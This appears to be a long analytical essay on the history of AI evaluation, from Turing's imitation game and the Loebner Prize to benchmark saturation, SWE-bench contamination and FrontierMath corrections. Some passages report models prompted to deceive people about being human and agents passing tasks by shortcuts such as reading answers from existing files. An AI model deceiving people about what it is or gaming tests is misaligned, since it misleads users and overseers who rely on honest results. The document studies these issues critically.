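Turing, a British mathematician, wanted to replace the question "can machines think?" with one that an experiment could settle. In his imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden witnesses, a person and a machine, and both try to persuade the interrogator that they are the human. If interrogators cannot reliably tell which is which, the machine passes. Turing reasoned that people judge one another's intelligence by behaviour, so they would have no grounds for denying intelligence to a machine that behaved the same way. He chose conversation because an interrogator can raise almost any subject, such as chess, arithmetic or poetry. Failing the test proves little about a machine's intelligence, since an intelligent machine might not seem human.

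Turing also predicted that by 2000 the average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this figure is part of the prediction, not the test. If interrogators are right 70% of the time, the prediction has come true, but they can still tell people from machines.

### The Loebner Prize

Hugh Loebner, a New York manufacturer of theatre equipment, promised $100,000 for the first program to pass the full test and a smaller prize every year for the most human-like entry. *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994) describes the first contest, held at Boston's Computer Museum in November 1991, where Shieber was a referee. The organisers knew that no program could pass, so they made the test easier. Each program and each hidden person chose one topic, and the judges had to keep to it and talk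 naturally, without "trickery or guile". The judges were members of the public with no special knowledge of computers.

Ten judges talked to six programs and two people for about seven minutes each, ranked them from least to most human, and drew a line between those they took for computers and those they took for people. The judges mistook a program for a person in 8 of 60 cases, and 5 of those involved the winner, a program by Joseph Weintraub. Its chosen topic was "whimsical conversation", so a judge could take a nonsensical reply for whimsy. It often repeated a judge's words with the pronouns swapped, a trick from ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum had written in the 1960s. Three judges took one of the two people, Cynthia Clay, for a computer, at least one of them because she knew so much about Shakespeare.

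Shieber called Weintraub's method "PARRY's finesse", after a 1970s program that imitated a paranoid patient. Psychiatrists who read the program's conversations could not tell them from those of real patients, because they expected evasive and irrelevant replies from both. Shieber thought Weintraub deserved to win under the rules, but objected to the contest because it rewarded "cheap tricks" and served no clear scientific purpose.

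Shieber compared the Loebner Prize with the Kremer Prize, which a British industrialist set up in 1959 for human-powered flight and an American team won in 1977. The Kremer Prize worked because the basic science already existed and the goal lay just beyond what engineers could do. Shieber then imagined a prize in 1492 for the highest human-powered flight, awarded every year. The first winner has springs on his shoes. A year is too short to invent the wing, so everyone builds bigger springs, and after 25 years the committee announces that flight has made little progress. Robert Epstein, who organised the Loebner contest, said after the event that little progress had been made since ELIZA. Shieber replied that the useful progress was in basic research on language, which would not help anyone win the next contest. He thought Loebner's money would be better spent on an award for promising research,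 chosen by experts.

Loebner answered the same year. According to *Intelligent Conversational Bot for Massive Online Open Courses (MOOCs)* (2016), he defended the competition as a tool for measuring the state of the art in AI. In effect, the two disagreed about whether programs get better at fooling a judge for a few minutes as AI improves. If they do, a yearly contest is useful even when every program fails.

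The later contests gave Loebner some support. The organisers dropped the limit on topics, and *Human-Computer Conversation* describes how the 1997 winner, CONVERSE, offered opinions on the previous night's news. But the 1998 winner claimed to be a 14-year-old girl stranded on a desert island, which excused odd replies much as whimsy had. The contest has since ended without anyone winning the $100,000.

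Nearly all the early entrants to the Loebner Prize were amateurs. Shieber explained that AI researchers stayed away because they realised that trying to win would not advance the field. The prize therefore cannot have done the damage that McCarthy attributed to chess tournaments. The public saw the Turing test as the mark of success in AI, but few researchers planned their work around it.

### Eugene Goostman, 2014

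On 8 June 2014 the University of Reading announced that a program had passed the Turing test for the first time (*Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history*, 2014). The program, Eugene Goostman, played a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, so gaps in its knowledge and mistakes in its English seemed natural. The organisers' blog post *Eugene Goostman has done it again!* reports that 30 judges, 30 hidden people and five programs took part in 150 tests. In each test, a judge questioned a person and a program side by side for five minutes. Goostman convinced 10 of the 30 judges that it was human, according to Imperial College London's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test*.

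The announcement treated Turing's prediction as the pass mark. The program convinced ten of the 30 judges (33%), one more than the 30% that the prediction implies, and the standard error with 30 judges is about 9 percentage points. The same program had convinced 29% of the judges at a similar event in 2012. By this standard, Weintraub's program had already passed in 1991, when it fooled half its judges under easier rules.

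AI researchers mostly reacted with disbelief to the claim that Goostman had passed the Turing test. Murray Shanahan of Imperial College disputed it in several interviews. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked the program whether a shoebox or Mount Everest was bigger, and it replied that it could not choose right now. Critics responded by looking for better tests, and in 2015 the psychologist Gary Marcus ran a workshop called Beyond the Turing Test at a major AI conference. There is no evidence that the result led any government or company to put new money into conversation research, whereas South Korea put new money into AI after AlphaGo.

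### Winograd schemas: a test that tricks should not pass

Hector Levesque, a Canadian AI researcher, had already proposed a replacement in 2010. It uses sentences such as this one:

The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence.

Readers take "they" to mean the councilmen. If "advocated" replaces "feared", "they" means the demonstrators. Only that word changes, so a reader needs some knowledge of how councils and demonstrators behave to choose correctly. Levesque called such a pair a Winograd schema, after Terry Winograd, who used this example in a 1972 thesis.

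*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan et al., 2022) is a history of the test co-written by Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who developed it with Levesque. The examiner picks one sentence of each pair at random and asks which of two things the pronoun refers to. A simple rule, such as choosing the noun nearest the pronoun, gives the same answer for both sentences, but the correct answers differ, so the rule is right half the time. Guessing also scores 50%, while people score about 95%. The rules of the test exclude sentences that word associations would give away, such as "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast," since "racecar" and "fast" often occur together.

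Writing good schemas was slow. Davis wrote about three an hour over a month in 2010, and the standard collection never grew beyond 285 sentences. For the only contest, at an AI conference in 2016, the organisers first used a set of 60 pronoun problems from books and other published texts, which were easier to collect. Six programs entered. Most contained only the knowledge needed for the published examples and did no better than chance on new ones. The best answered 35 out of 60 correctly (58%), little more than one standard error above guessing.

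Three years later, language models had beaten the test. These are neural networks that learn from large amounts of text to predict missing or following words. Such a model can solve a schema by putting each candidate in place of the pronoun and comparing the probabilities of the two sentences. Developers also trained the best systems on examples written in the style of the test.

| Date | Test | Result |
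|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 60 related pronoun problems | best entry 58% |
| 2018 | schemas rewritten for GLUE, a collection of language tests | no better than always giving the commonest answer |
| May 2019 | standard set of 273 sentences | 72.5% |
| June 2019 | the GLUE version | 89.0% |
| November 2019 | standard set of 273 sentences | 90.1% |

Several researchers had predicted this outcome. In 2011 Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, told Davis in a letter that the challenge would lead clever engineers to find tricks for one narrow kind of sentence without solving the general problem of understanding. That year Ed Hovy, a language researcher, told Morgenstern that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve the challenge. Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the first system to do much better than chance.

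Kocijan and colleagues conclude that their critics were right, and that solving the schemas does not demonstrate common sense. They cite three reasons other researchers have given for the high scores: generous scoring, clues left in the sentences, and answers or reasoning that the models had picked up from their training text. When those researchers corrected for these problems, performance dropped significantly. Models that chose the right noun also often failed to give, or even recognise, the right explanation.

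The leftover clues are the easiest of the three to measure. Human annotators found that simple word associations were enough to answer 37 of the 273 sentences. A program that got all 37 right and guessed the rest would score about 57%, so these clues explain only a small part of the 90%. The rest must come from the other two causes or from real knowledge about the world, and the total score does not show how much each contributed.

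Researchers later adapted the schemas to measure whether translation and language systems assume that, say, a chief executive must be a man. Others built larger sets of schemas with the help of online workers, though many of the new sentences broke Levesque's rules. By 2022 Davis had counted 157 benchmarks of common sense. DARPA set up several large programmes on common-sense reasoning in the 2010s, but Kocijan and colleagues do not attribute them to the challenge. They write that research on common sense was growing in absolute terms but shrinking as a share of AI research.

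The paper's examples of remaining failures, such as nonsensical answers from language models, come from the systems of 2022. Later models make far fewer such mistakes, so the paper is not evidence that today's systems lack common sense. It does show that the 2019 scores did not prove models had common sense then.

### Amazon's Alexa Prize

In September 2016, a few months after the Winograd contest, Amazon announced a competition that did not require machines to pass as human. Users of its voice assistant, Alexa, would know they were talking to a machine, and the competition would test whether they enjoyed it. The grand prize would go to a "socialbot" that could hold a coherent and engaging conversation for 20 minutes and earn an average rating of at least 4 out of 5.

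Anyone with an Alexa device could say "let's chat" and reach one of the competing bots, as *Speech Sentiment and Customer Satisfaction Estimation in Socialbot Conversations* (2020) explains. Afterwards Alexa asked them how they felt about speaking with the bot again, on a scale of 1 to 5. This gave the university teams a steady supply of conversations with ordinary people, which the Loebner entrants never had.

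*Building A User-Centric and Content-Driven Socialbot* (2020) gives the results of the first two finals, in which a panel rated conversations between the bots and selected people. The 2017 winner, Sounding Board, had an average rating of 3.17 and an average conversation length of 10 minutes 22 seconds. The 2018 winner, Gunrock, averaged 3.1 and 9 minutes 59 seconds. Both bots reached about half the required length and were well below the required rating.

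Conversations with the public were far shorter. *Conversational AI* (2018), the organisers' report on the first year, gives a median of 1 minute 53 seconds for the 2017 finalists, although their average public rating rose from 2.77 to 3.45 during the competition. Just before the finals, Amazon's analysts still judged about 11% of the finalists' replies incorrect, irrelevant or inappropriate. *Advancing the State of the Art in Open Domain Dialog Systems* (2018) reports a median of only 2 minutes 8 seconds for all the bots at the end of the 2018 semi-finals.

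Both measures are flawed. Many people reached a bot by accident and stopped after a turn or two, which lowered the median length. Ratings came only from people who chose to give one. Teams could also tune their bots to the target. *Athena 2.0* (2021) describes a bot whose designers scored each topic by multiplying the number of utterances by the user's rating, then steered conversations towards topics that did well. In the 2021 semi-finals the average rating across all the bots was 3.41, up from 2.87 at the same stage in 2017 but still well short of 4.

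ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, overtook Amazon's socialbot contest by letting anyone talk for hours with a general language model that nobody had designed for small talk. Amazon finished a fifth round of the contest in 2023, and by 2024 its competition for universities had turned to the security of AI systems that write code. This looks like reallocation, since Amazon changed the subject before the socialbot contest's target was met. The timing is consistent with ChatGPT being a reason for the change but does not prove it.

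### The controlled tests

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran the experiment that Turing had described. The two cognitive scientists recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person played eight games, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator used a split screen to message a person and an AI system at the same time for up to five minutes, then chose which was human. They analysed 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages each.

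The researchers gave the models one of two prompts. The basic prompt told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human. It also included useful facts such as recent news. The persona prompt added an instruction to act as an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator picked the AI system as the human, so at 50% interrogators did no better than chance.

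| AI witness | Students | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The study included ELIZA because inattentive interrogators would also produce a rate near 50%. Interrogators identified the person in 77% of the games against ELIZA, so they could detect a weak imitation. When given a persona, GPT-4.5 did significantly better than chance in both groups, which means interrogators chose it as the human more often than they chose the real person.

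Five minutes may be too short to catch a good imitator, so Jones and Bergen ran a third study with 205 people and 396 games of 15 minutes each. They used GPT-5 with the same persona because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. The extra time did not help the interrogators. GPT-5 won 59% of its games, Llama won 56% and ELIZA won 17%.

GPT-4.5 still used a persona, the target of Shieber's old complaint. The slangy introvert resembles the whimsical talker and the Ukrainian boy, because people expect short, casual answers from such a character. The persona prompt doubled the model's win rate. Jones and Bergen reply that the persona cannot be the whole explanation, since a trick only makes the model look plausible, while the interrogator compares it directly with a real person. The reply is fair but incomplete, because the human witnesses had no coaching. Jones and Bergen themselves suggest that people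 might have done as well as the model if they too had played a 19-year-old who uses slang.

The scores also fail to measure progress, which Loebner wanted his contest to do. With the basic prompt, GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, a keyword-matching program about sixty years older, though GPT-4o was far more capable by any other standard. Whether a system passes depends heavily on how well it fits the interrogator's idea of a person, and that idea has changed. Only 12% of the games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, the kind Turing imagined, while 61% included small talk. Interrogators who judged a witness to be human because it did not know something were right more often than most. In 1991, Cynthia Clay's knowledge of Shakespeare made some judges suspect that she was a machine.

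### Replications and their reception

Three-party experiments on this scale are still rare, but other researchers have tested the result in other settings. The Finnish experiment in *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) was expected to expose the model by using a less common language and culture, but the model met the pass mark the researchers had set in advance. In 36 games, the judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times. With so few games, their true success rate could plausibly be between about a third and two thirds, so this is weak evidence that the model and humans are equally convincing.

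*Who are you?* reports a contrasting result from an earlier and much larger online game, in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a model. They identified their partner correctly in 68% of games overall and in 60% of those against a model. The two results do not contradict each other, because the models in the game were older and each player saw only one partner. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) extended the Turing test beyond conversation to tasks such as captioning images and estimating colours, in 72,191 tests with 37 AI systems and 1,916 human judges.

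Other groups now use the Turing test to study detection and human expectations, a modest reallocation of effort within a small research community. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) makes language models the judges, asking them to identify the human in each of 557 pairs of conversations from the experiments by Jones and Bergen. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) puts several people and several AI systems into the same test.

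It is harder to establish whether any laboratory or funder changed course because of these results. The companies had little reason to, because their assistants are meant to say that they are AI, and a model that does so immediately loses the game. Jones and Bergen describe the test as a direct measure of how well a model can deceive people about what it is, so a high score is more useful for warning people about a model than for advertising it.

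### ChatGPT and the money

The timing rules out the Turing test as the cause of the investment boom in language models. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019 and announced a further investment of several billion dollars in January 2023, less than two months after ChatGPT's release. Jones and Bergen circulated their first three-party results more than two years later. The large online game also came after ChatGPT's release.

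ChatGPT's release put a language model in a free chat window, where investors could watch the public use it. This was not a result on any test of conversation, but it gave investors more relevant evidence than whether a judge could pick out the machine. People can find a program useful while knowing it is a machine, and ELIZA and Goostman had fooled people without being useful. Amazon had come closest to this kind of evidence by recording user ratings and conversation length, but those measured enjoyment of small talk, whereas people used ChatGPT to write, study and program.

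The timing strongly supports ChatGPT as the cause of the investment, but the evidence that it determined the amounts is weaker. A deal of that size takes time to negotiate, and Microsoft already knew OpenAI's models well, so some of the money would probably have arrived without the chatbot. Specialists had also found rising scores on written benchmarks persuasive for several years. ChatGPT more likely increased and sped up investment that had already begun, much as the Lee match did with South Korea's AI plan.

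Shieber's analogy of the springs fits this history well. The programs that finally passed came from research on predicting text, not from the contest entries. For decades, that research would have looked irrelevant to anyone following the annual contest. Shieber had written that many small results might lead to a dramatic demonstration "at an unpredictable time in the future".

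## Language-model benchmarks since 2018: replacement at growing speed

People argued about the Turing test for 75 years before a program passed it under controlled conditions. The written tests that researchers use to compare language models have each lasted one to four years, and someone has usually published a harder test before the old one was exhausted.

### Six tests in eight years

In April 2018 a team led from New York University released GLUE, which averages a system's scores on nine English tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. The best system at release scored about 70 out of 100. Models first trained on large amounts of text soon did much better, and in June 2019 one passed the 87.1 scored by non-experts. By then the team had published SuperGLUE, which has a similar format and harder tasks. A model passed its human baseline of 89.8 in January 2021.

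MMLU, released in September 2020, has nearly 16,000 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, from school mathematics to law. GPT-3, OpenAI's best model at the time, got 43.9% right. By July 2024 the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta scored between 88.6% and 88.7%.

GPQA followed in November 2023, with graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry designed so that a web search would not answer them. GPT-4 scored 39%. Greg Burnham, head of benchmarking at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tests AI systems, said on an Epoch AI podcast in May 2026 that GPQA was only really saturated in the winter of 2025. He credited the effort that went into it. Experts tried to answer one another's questions, so the makers knew that physicists found the chemistry questions hard. Scores jumped with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before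 answering, but there was still room for improvement.

The next two tests moved away from exam questions. SWE-bench Verified, released in August 2024, tests whether a model can repair real software. Epoch AI launched FrontierMath that November, with unpublished problems by professional mathematicians, and leading models at first solved fewer than 2% of them. In July 2025 Epoch AI added 50 harder problems, called Tier 4. 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a Chinese technology outlet's account of the test, reports that most of the problem writers were professors and postdoctoral researchers. Each did a few weeks of research and condensed it into a problem whose answer a computer could check.

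The table gives each test's best score at launch and when it stopped being useful for ranking the leading models. Nobody has applied one rule for choosing that end point to all six tests. For GLUE and SuperGLUE, it is the date a model passed the human baseline, and for MMLU it is the date of the three-way tie. The last three dates follow the judgement of Burnham, OpenAI and Epoch AI.

| Test | Launch, best score | End point, best score | Months | Points gained per month | Next test, launch |
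|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE | April 2018, 70 | June 2019, 88 | 14 | 1.3 | SuperGLUE, May 2019 |
| SuperGLUE | May 2019, 71.5 | January 2021, 90 | 20 | 0.9 | MMLU, September 2020 |
| MMLU | September 2020, 44% | July 2024, 89% | 46 | 1.0 | GPQA, November 2023 |
| GPQA | November 2023, 39% | winter 2025, 92% | about 24 | 2.2 | Humanity's Last Exam, January 2025 |
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024, 33% | February 2026, 81% | 18 | 2.7 | SWE-bench Pro, September 2025 |
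| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025, 5% | September 2026, 98% | 14 | 6.6 | FrontierMath: Open Problems, January 2026 |

El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, write that the life of a benchmark has shrunk from years to months. The table only partly supports this. Each interval since MMLU is shorter than the one before, but GLUE lasted no longer than Tier 4, and the recent trend is based on four intervals, each with a different kind of end point.

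The gain in scores over that time has changed more clearly. In 14 months GLUE scores rose 18 points, while Tier 4 scores rose about 93. The monthly rates are only a rough guide, because a percentage point is not equivalent across tests and GPQA's later scores come from its 198-question Diamond subset. Still, the rates more than double twice after MMLU, which is hard to explain by the choice of dates alone.

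El Filali and Bedar also report advice from Ofir Press, a co-creator of SWE-bench, that frontier models should score between 0.1% and 10% on a test when it is released. If they score 80%, he considers the test dead. Tier 4 met this standard but lasted only as long as GLUE, where scores started at 70.

### SWE-bench Verified: a plateau in the answer key

SWE-bench, published in 2023, takes its problems from GitHub, a website where programmers share code and report bugs. A model receives a bug report and the unfixed code, and has to write a fix. The scoring program then runs tests the model has not seen to check that the bug is gone and that the fix has not broken anything else.

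Many of the original SWE-bench problems were faulty, so OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500. It wanted the verified set partly for safety reasons, because the ability to complete software tasks alone was a key part of how it judged the risk from autonomous models (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024).

In the six months to February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the company's investigation into whether the models or the test caused the slowdown. At least six engineers examined each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of those problems.

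The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was tests that accepted only one way of writing the fix. In one problem the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that is not in the bug report, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another 18.8% the tests checked for things that were not in the report. One report described a single error in a mathematics library, but the tests came from a fix for three errors.

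These percentages imply that about 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark, are faulty. If no honest solution could pass them, the highest possible score would be about 84%, a ceiling that OpenAI does not calculate. The record was already within three points of it, so the plateau was closer to saturation than to stagnation, even though a fifth of the problems remained unsolved.

A model could still exceed that ceiling if it had seen the answers. OpenAI first noticed this in its own GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests require a parameter, `edit_only`, that the bug report does not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that the software's developers had added this parameter around version 4.1.

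OpenAI then had GPT-5 spend up to 15 turns on each problem trying to draw out what GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash remembered. All three had seen at least some of the problems or solutions. Claude quoted a programmer's comment from the code word for word, and Gemini reproduced details of a fix given only the problem's identification number. OpenAI also found evidence that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen in training. Faulty grading therefore lowered scores while contamination raised them, and readers could not tell from the total score how large either effect was.

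OpenAI had a commercial reason to play the test down, because Anthropic held the record. But its account also reflects badly on its own models, and it prints the examples for others to check. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now carries the label "Flawed". The audit covered only problems that a strong model had trouble with, so it could not measure how often the tests accept a wrong fix for the other 362.

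OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro in its place after the same probing found fewer and milder cases of contamination there. Seven months later, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its next major model, gave no score on either test.

### FrontierMath: how much of the rise is real

The scores of 5% in July 2025 and 97.6% in September 2026 come from different versions of Tier 4. OpenAI had found more errors than expected while using FrontierMath, so Epoch AI screened every problem with two AI models and asked mathematicians to check the suspicious ones. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed 7.

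| Model | Best Tier 4 score | Version |
|---|---|---|
| best model at launch, July 2025 | about 5% | original |
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | original |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19% | original |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | original |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | corrected |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | corrected |

The correction must explain some of the jump from 38% to 83%. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports the 38%, or 18 of 48 private problems. If all the faulty problems were unsolvable, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18 of about 30 sound ones, or roughly 60%. The same adjustment raises the launch score only from 5% to about 8%, so the correction accounts for almost none of the rise over the whole period.

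The errors may also have misled a forecast. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, from October 2025, pooled every run of every model and found that 57% of the problems had been solved at least once. It estimated that this share would stay below 70% however many times the runs were repeated. The later audit found no errors in 58% of the problems. Some of the errors may have been too small to change an answer, so the similarity between 57% and 58% could be a coincidence, but models were probably closer to the test's true ceiling than people realized.

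OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and can see 28 of the original 48 private Tier 4 problems, with their solutions. If it had trained on them, its models should have done better on those than on the 20 that Epoch AI withholds. GPT-5.4 Pro instead solved 25% of the shared problems and 55% of the withheld ones. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reported a similar pattern for GPT-5 Pro, with five of the eight problems it solved at least once coming from the withheld set. The samples are small, but there is no sign in these results that OpenAI's access inflated its scores.

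Epoch AI declared Tier 4 saturated when GPT-6 Astra solved the one problem that no model had solved. Jay Pantone of Marquette University, who wrote the problem, told Epoch AI that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas this solution was close to his own. Epoch AI had written that some Tier 4 problems might remain unsolved by AI for decades.

Tier 4 was not yet saturated by Akhtar and colleagues' definition, though. The corrected version has 41 private problems, so a score of 97.6% means 40 solved. The fifth-best model in OpenAI's comparison scored 73.2%, which gives a saturation index of 0.18, in the low band. GPQA Diamond has an index of 0.93, with six models between 92.6% and 96.0% in OpenAI's table. Tier 4 could no longer measure progress by the best model, but it still separated that model from its competitors.

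### Epoch AI's answer: give up one of four features

Burnham's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (Epoch AI, 2026) argues that the usual design for a reasoning test is obsolete. Such a test consists of text tasks that a computer can grade, that an expert can do in a few hours each, and on which experts still outperform models. Burnham proposes that test makers give up at least one of these features, and thinks each choice leaves plenty of room for new tests.

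| Feature given up | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | finding the step in a furniture manual that first uses a given part | top models about 40%, May 2026 |
| Short tasks | rewriting a whole program without seeing its code | done for a 16,000-line program, not for the largest, May 2026 |
| Easy grading | research proofs that human referees mark | best system 9 of 10, October 2026 |
| Expert superiority | problems that no mathematician has solved | best model 2 of 68, September 2026 |

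The first example came from a staff outing at which Burnham's team laid out and labelled the pieces of an IKEA kit. The second, MirrorCode, shows how hard it is to keep a benchmark ahead of the models. Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI gives a model a program's documentation and a working copy that it can run but not read. He expected the test to be very hard, but by the time he described it on the podcast, models had already completed many of the early tasks, including one that he guessed would take an engineer several weeks. They still could not do the tasks with programs of about 100,000 lines at the budgets he had tried.

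For the third, Burnham suggests using existing venues where people judge one another's work. The official judges of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad marked AI solutions by the same rules as students' solutions, and he would like law reviews and short-story prizes to do the same. First Proof (2026) does something similar for research mathematics. In October, 30 experts met at Carnegie Mellon University to mark anonymous solutions to ten problems with known answers of up to 12 pages. They graded writing and citation as well as correctness. Only 4 of GPT-6 Astra's 10 solutions had adequate citations, a weakness that a program checking final answers would have missed.

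Benchmarks have gained the most room for improvement by dropping the requirement that humans outperform models. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 open problems from a list connected with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs, on a budget of $300. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of the problems, and four other systems solved none.

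Since May, models have used up much of the room that Burnham saw. He had named ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle and game tests, as arguably an example of the first kind. On its third edition, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Sol's successor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% under the standard setup, in which the model carries forward only its own notes, and 99.9% when the software also preserved its earlier reasoning.

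These kinds of tests also cost more, up to millions of dollars. Adamczewski argues that their value grows too, because knowing what AI can do becomes more important. Burnham suggests trying a few sample tasks on current models before building the rest. He also thinks a test that is saturated on release is still informative, because it replaces a vague impression of progress with a number.

### Nadgir and colleagues' answer: keep the test

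In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) object to replacing every saturated test with a harder one, a practice they call "retire-and-replace". They argue that it suits developers who want to rank models by accuracy, but leaves out most of what a user needs to know. In their terms, a benchmark is not necessarily saturated when accuracy on it is.

Nadgir and colleagues examined CORE-Bench Hard, which gives an AI agent the code and data behind a scientific paper and asks it to reproduce the results. An agent is a model together with a scaffold, the software that lets the model run commands and see their output. After one agent came close to a perfect score, they read records of the agents' runs. They found 15 tasks with errors and 20 that an agent could answer by a shortcut, such as reading the result from a file that already contained it. Weaker agents had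 rarely got far enough to expose these faults.

They repaired or removed the faulty tasks and added ten, making a corrected version with 39 tasks. On this version, the best agent scored 100%, and several others scored 97.4%. On a separate set of 19 tasks, mostly from fields the original had not covered, the top five agents were again too close to separate. The agents' skill therefore seems to carry over to other fields, though the margins of error are wide with only 19 tasks.

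With accuracy out of the way, other differences stood out:

- **Cost.** GPT-5.3-Codex matched the accuracy of GPT-5.4 at its high setting for about 60% less money.
- **Scaffold.** GPT-5.4 scored 94.9% with OpenAI's own scaffold and 51.3% with one called CORE-Agent. Claude Opus 4.5 got 82.1% with each of two scaffolds, but the two disagreed on 12 of the 39 tasks.
- **Self-knowledge.** Five agents passed 93% of repeated runs but reported an average confidence of 32%. None could tell its correct answers from its wrong ones better than chance.

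The last result matters to anyone who must decide which answers to check, and an accuracy score would not reveal it. In the repeated runs, more accurate agents were also more consistent, so consistency may soon saturate too.

Nadgir and colleagues then measured whether agents help people reproduce research results. They chose one result from each of 20 papers in machine learning and the social sciences. Five team members, all with master's degrees in data science, made ten attempts each, five with an agent and five without. The team randomized the assignments and their order, and nobody worked on a paper they had helped to select. The agent was GPT-5.4 at its highest setting. In the manual runs, people could search the web but not use AI, and every run stopped after three hours.

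On average, the manual runs took 2.11 times as long as the assisted ones. Five of the 25 manual runs hit the time limit and none of the assisted ones did, so the true difference is probably larger. In 19 of the 25 assisted runs, the agent did everything except the setup. People intervened in the other six, once to redirect the agent after major errors.

The experiment measured speed but not correctness, because nobody had an independent answer to check the reproductions against. The five people were co-authors of the study and knew whether they were using the agent, and random assignment cannot remove the effect of their expectations. Since the agent mostly worked alone, the result is better evidence about replacing a person's work on such tasks than about collaboration.

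The proposals from Epoch AI and from Nadgir and colleagues compete for the same researchers' time but serve different needs. Finding out whether the best model has improved requires a test on which scores can still rise. People who want to use a model for a task it can already do learn more from its cost, its reliability and a trial with real users. Evaluations of this second kind get less attention, probably because they do not produce a new record.

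### What steers the laboratories now

Shunyu Yao, then a researcher at OpenAI, argued in an April 2025 essay, *The Second Half*, that choosing what to evaluate now matters more than inventing methods. His argument has four steps:

1. AI researchers used to earn their reputations with new methods, and far more papers cite those methods than the tests they beat.
2. A general recipe now exists, which combines pretraining on huge amounts of text, large scale, and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success. A method designed for one task might gain 5%, while the next general model gains 30% without aiming at that task.
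3. Harder tests of the same kind therefore fall to the same recipe, and sooner each time.
4. Yet AI has had little effect on the economy, because the tests differ from real work. They run without a person taking part and treat every task as separate, whereas an employee deals with colleagues and learns from one job to the next.

Yao concluded that researchers should design evaluations around real usefulness, then apply the recipe and look for new methods where it fails.

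General models overtook both GPQA and Tier 4 within 18 months of the essay, which supports his third step. Adamczewski's experience supports the fourth. He said that if someone had told him in 2020 that AI would answer questions like GPQA's, he would have predicted much larger economic effects than he saw when models reached 50%. Burnham partly disagreed, citing the enormous investment in AI and its growing revenue as evidence that the scores had been a sign of something important, even if people got the timing and form wrong.

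The second step of Yao's argument is weaker than it looks. Reasoning models were a new method in 2024, and they caused the sharpest rise in GPQA scores. Yao counts them as part of the recipe, but someone relying on the 2023 recipe would have missed them. Realism does not protect a test either. SWE-bench, which Yao co-authored, takes its problems from real work, but faulty grading and contamination still undermined its successor.

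Laboratories largely do what he recommended, though much of it in private. Of the 40 rows in the results tables that OpenAI published with GPT-6 Astra, nine come from tests it describes as internal, on subjects such as moving databases and designing drugs. One of these is a version of ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software weaknesses into working attacks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the original, but OpenAI worried that models had seen the older weaknesses in training, so it built a version from those of the previous three months. The score fell to 39%, though the newer weaknesses may also be harder. El Filali and Bedar report a consensus among practitioners that good evaluations are a company's real competitive advantage, which would also explain why companies keep them secret.

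Companies also buy training environments, which are simulated workplaces or tasks where a model practises and earns rewards through automatic scoring. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them within a year. Like a benchmark, an environment consists of a set of tasks and a scoring rule, so a company that buys one is choosing both what to evaluate and what to teach. This blurs Yao's distinction between evaluation and method. It also makes outside tests harder to interpret because, as Burnham remarked, if a model improved on a hidden test, outsiders could not know whether it had become more capable in general or its developer had bought an environment that resembled the test.

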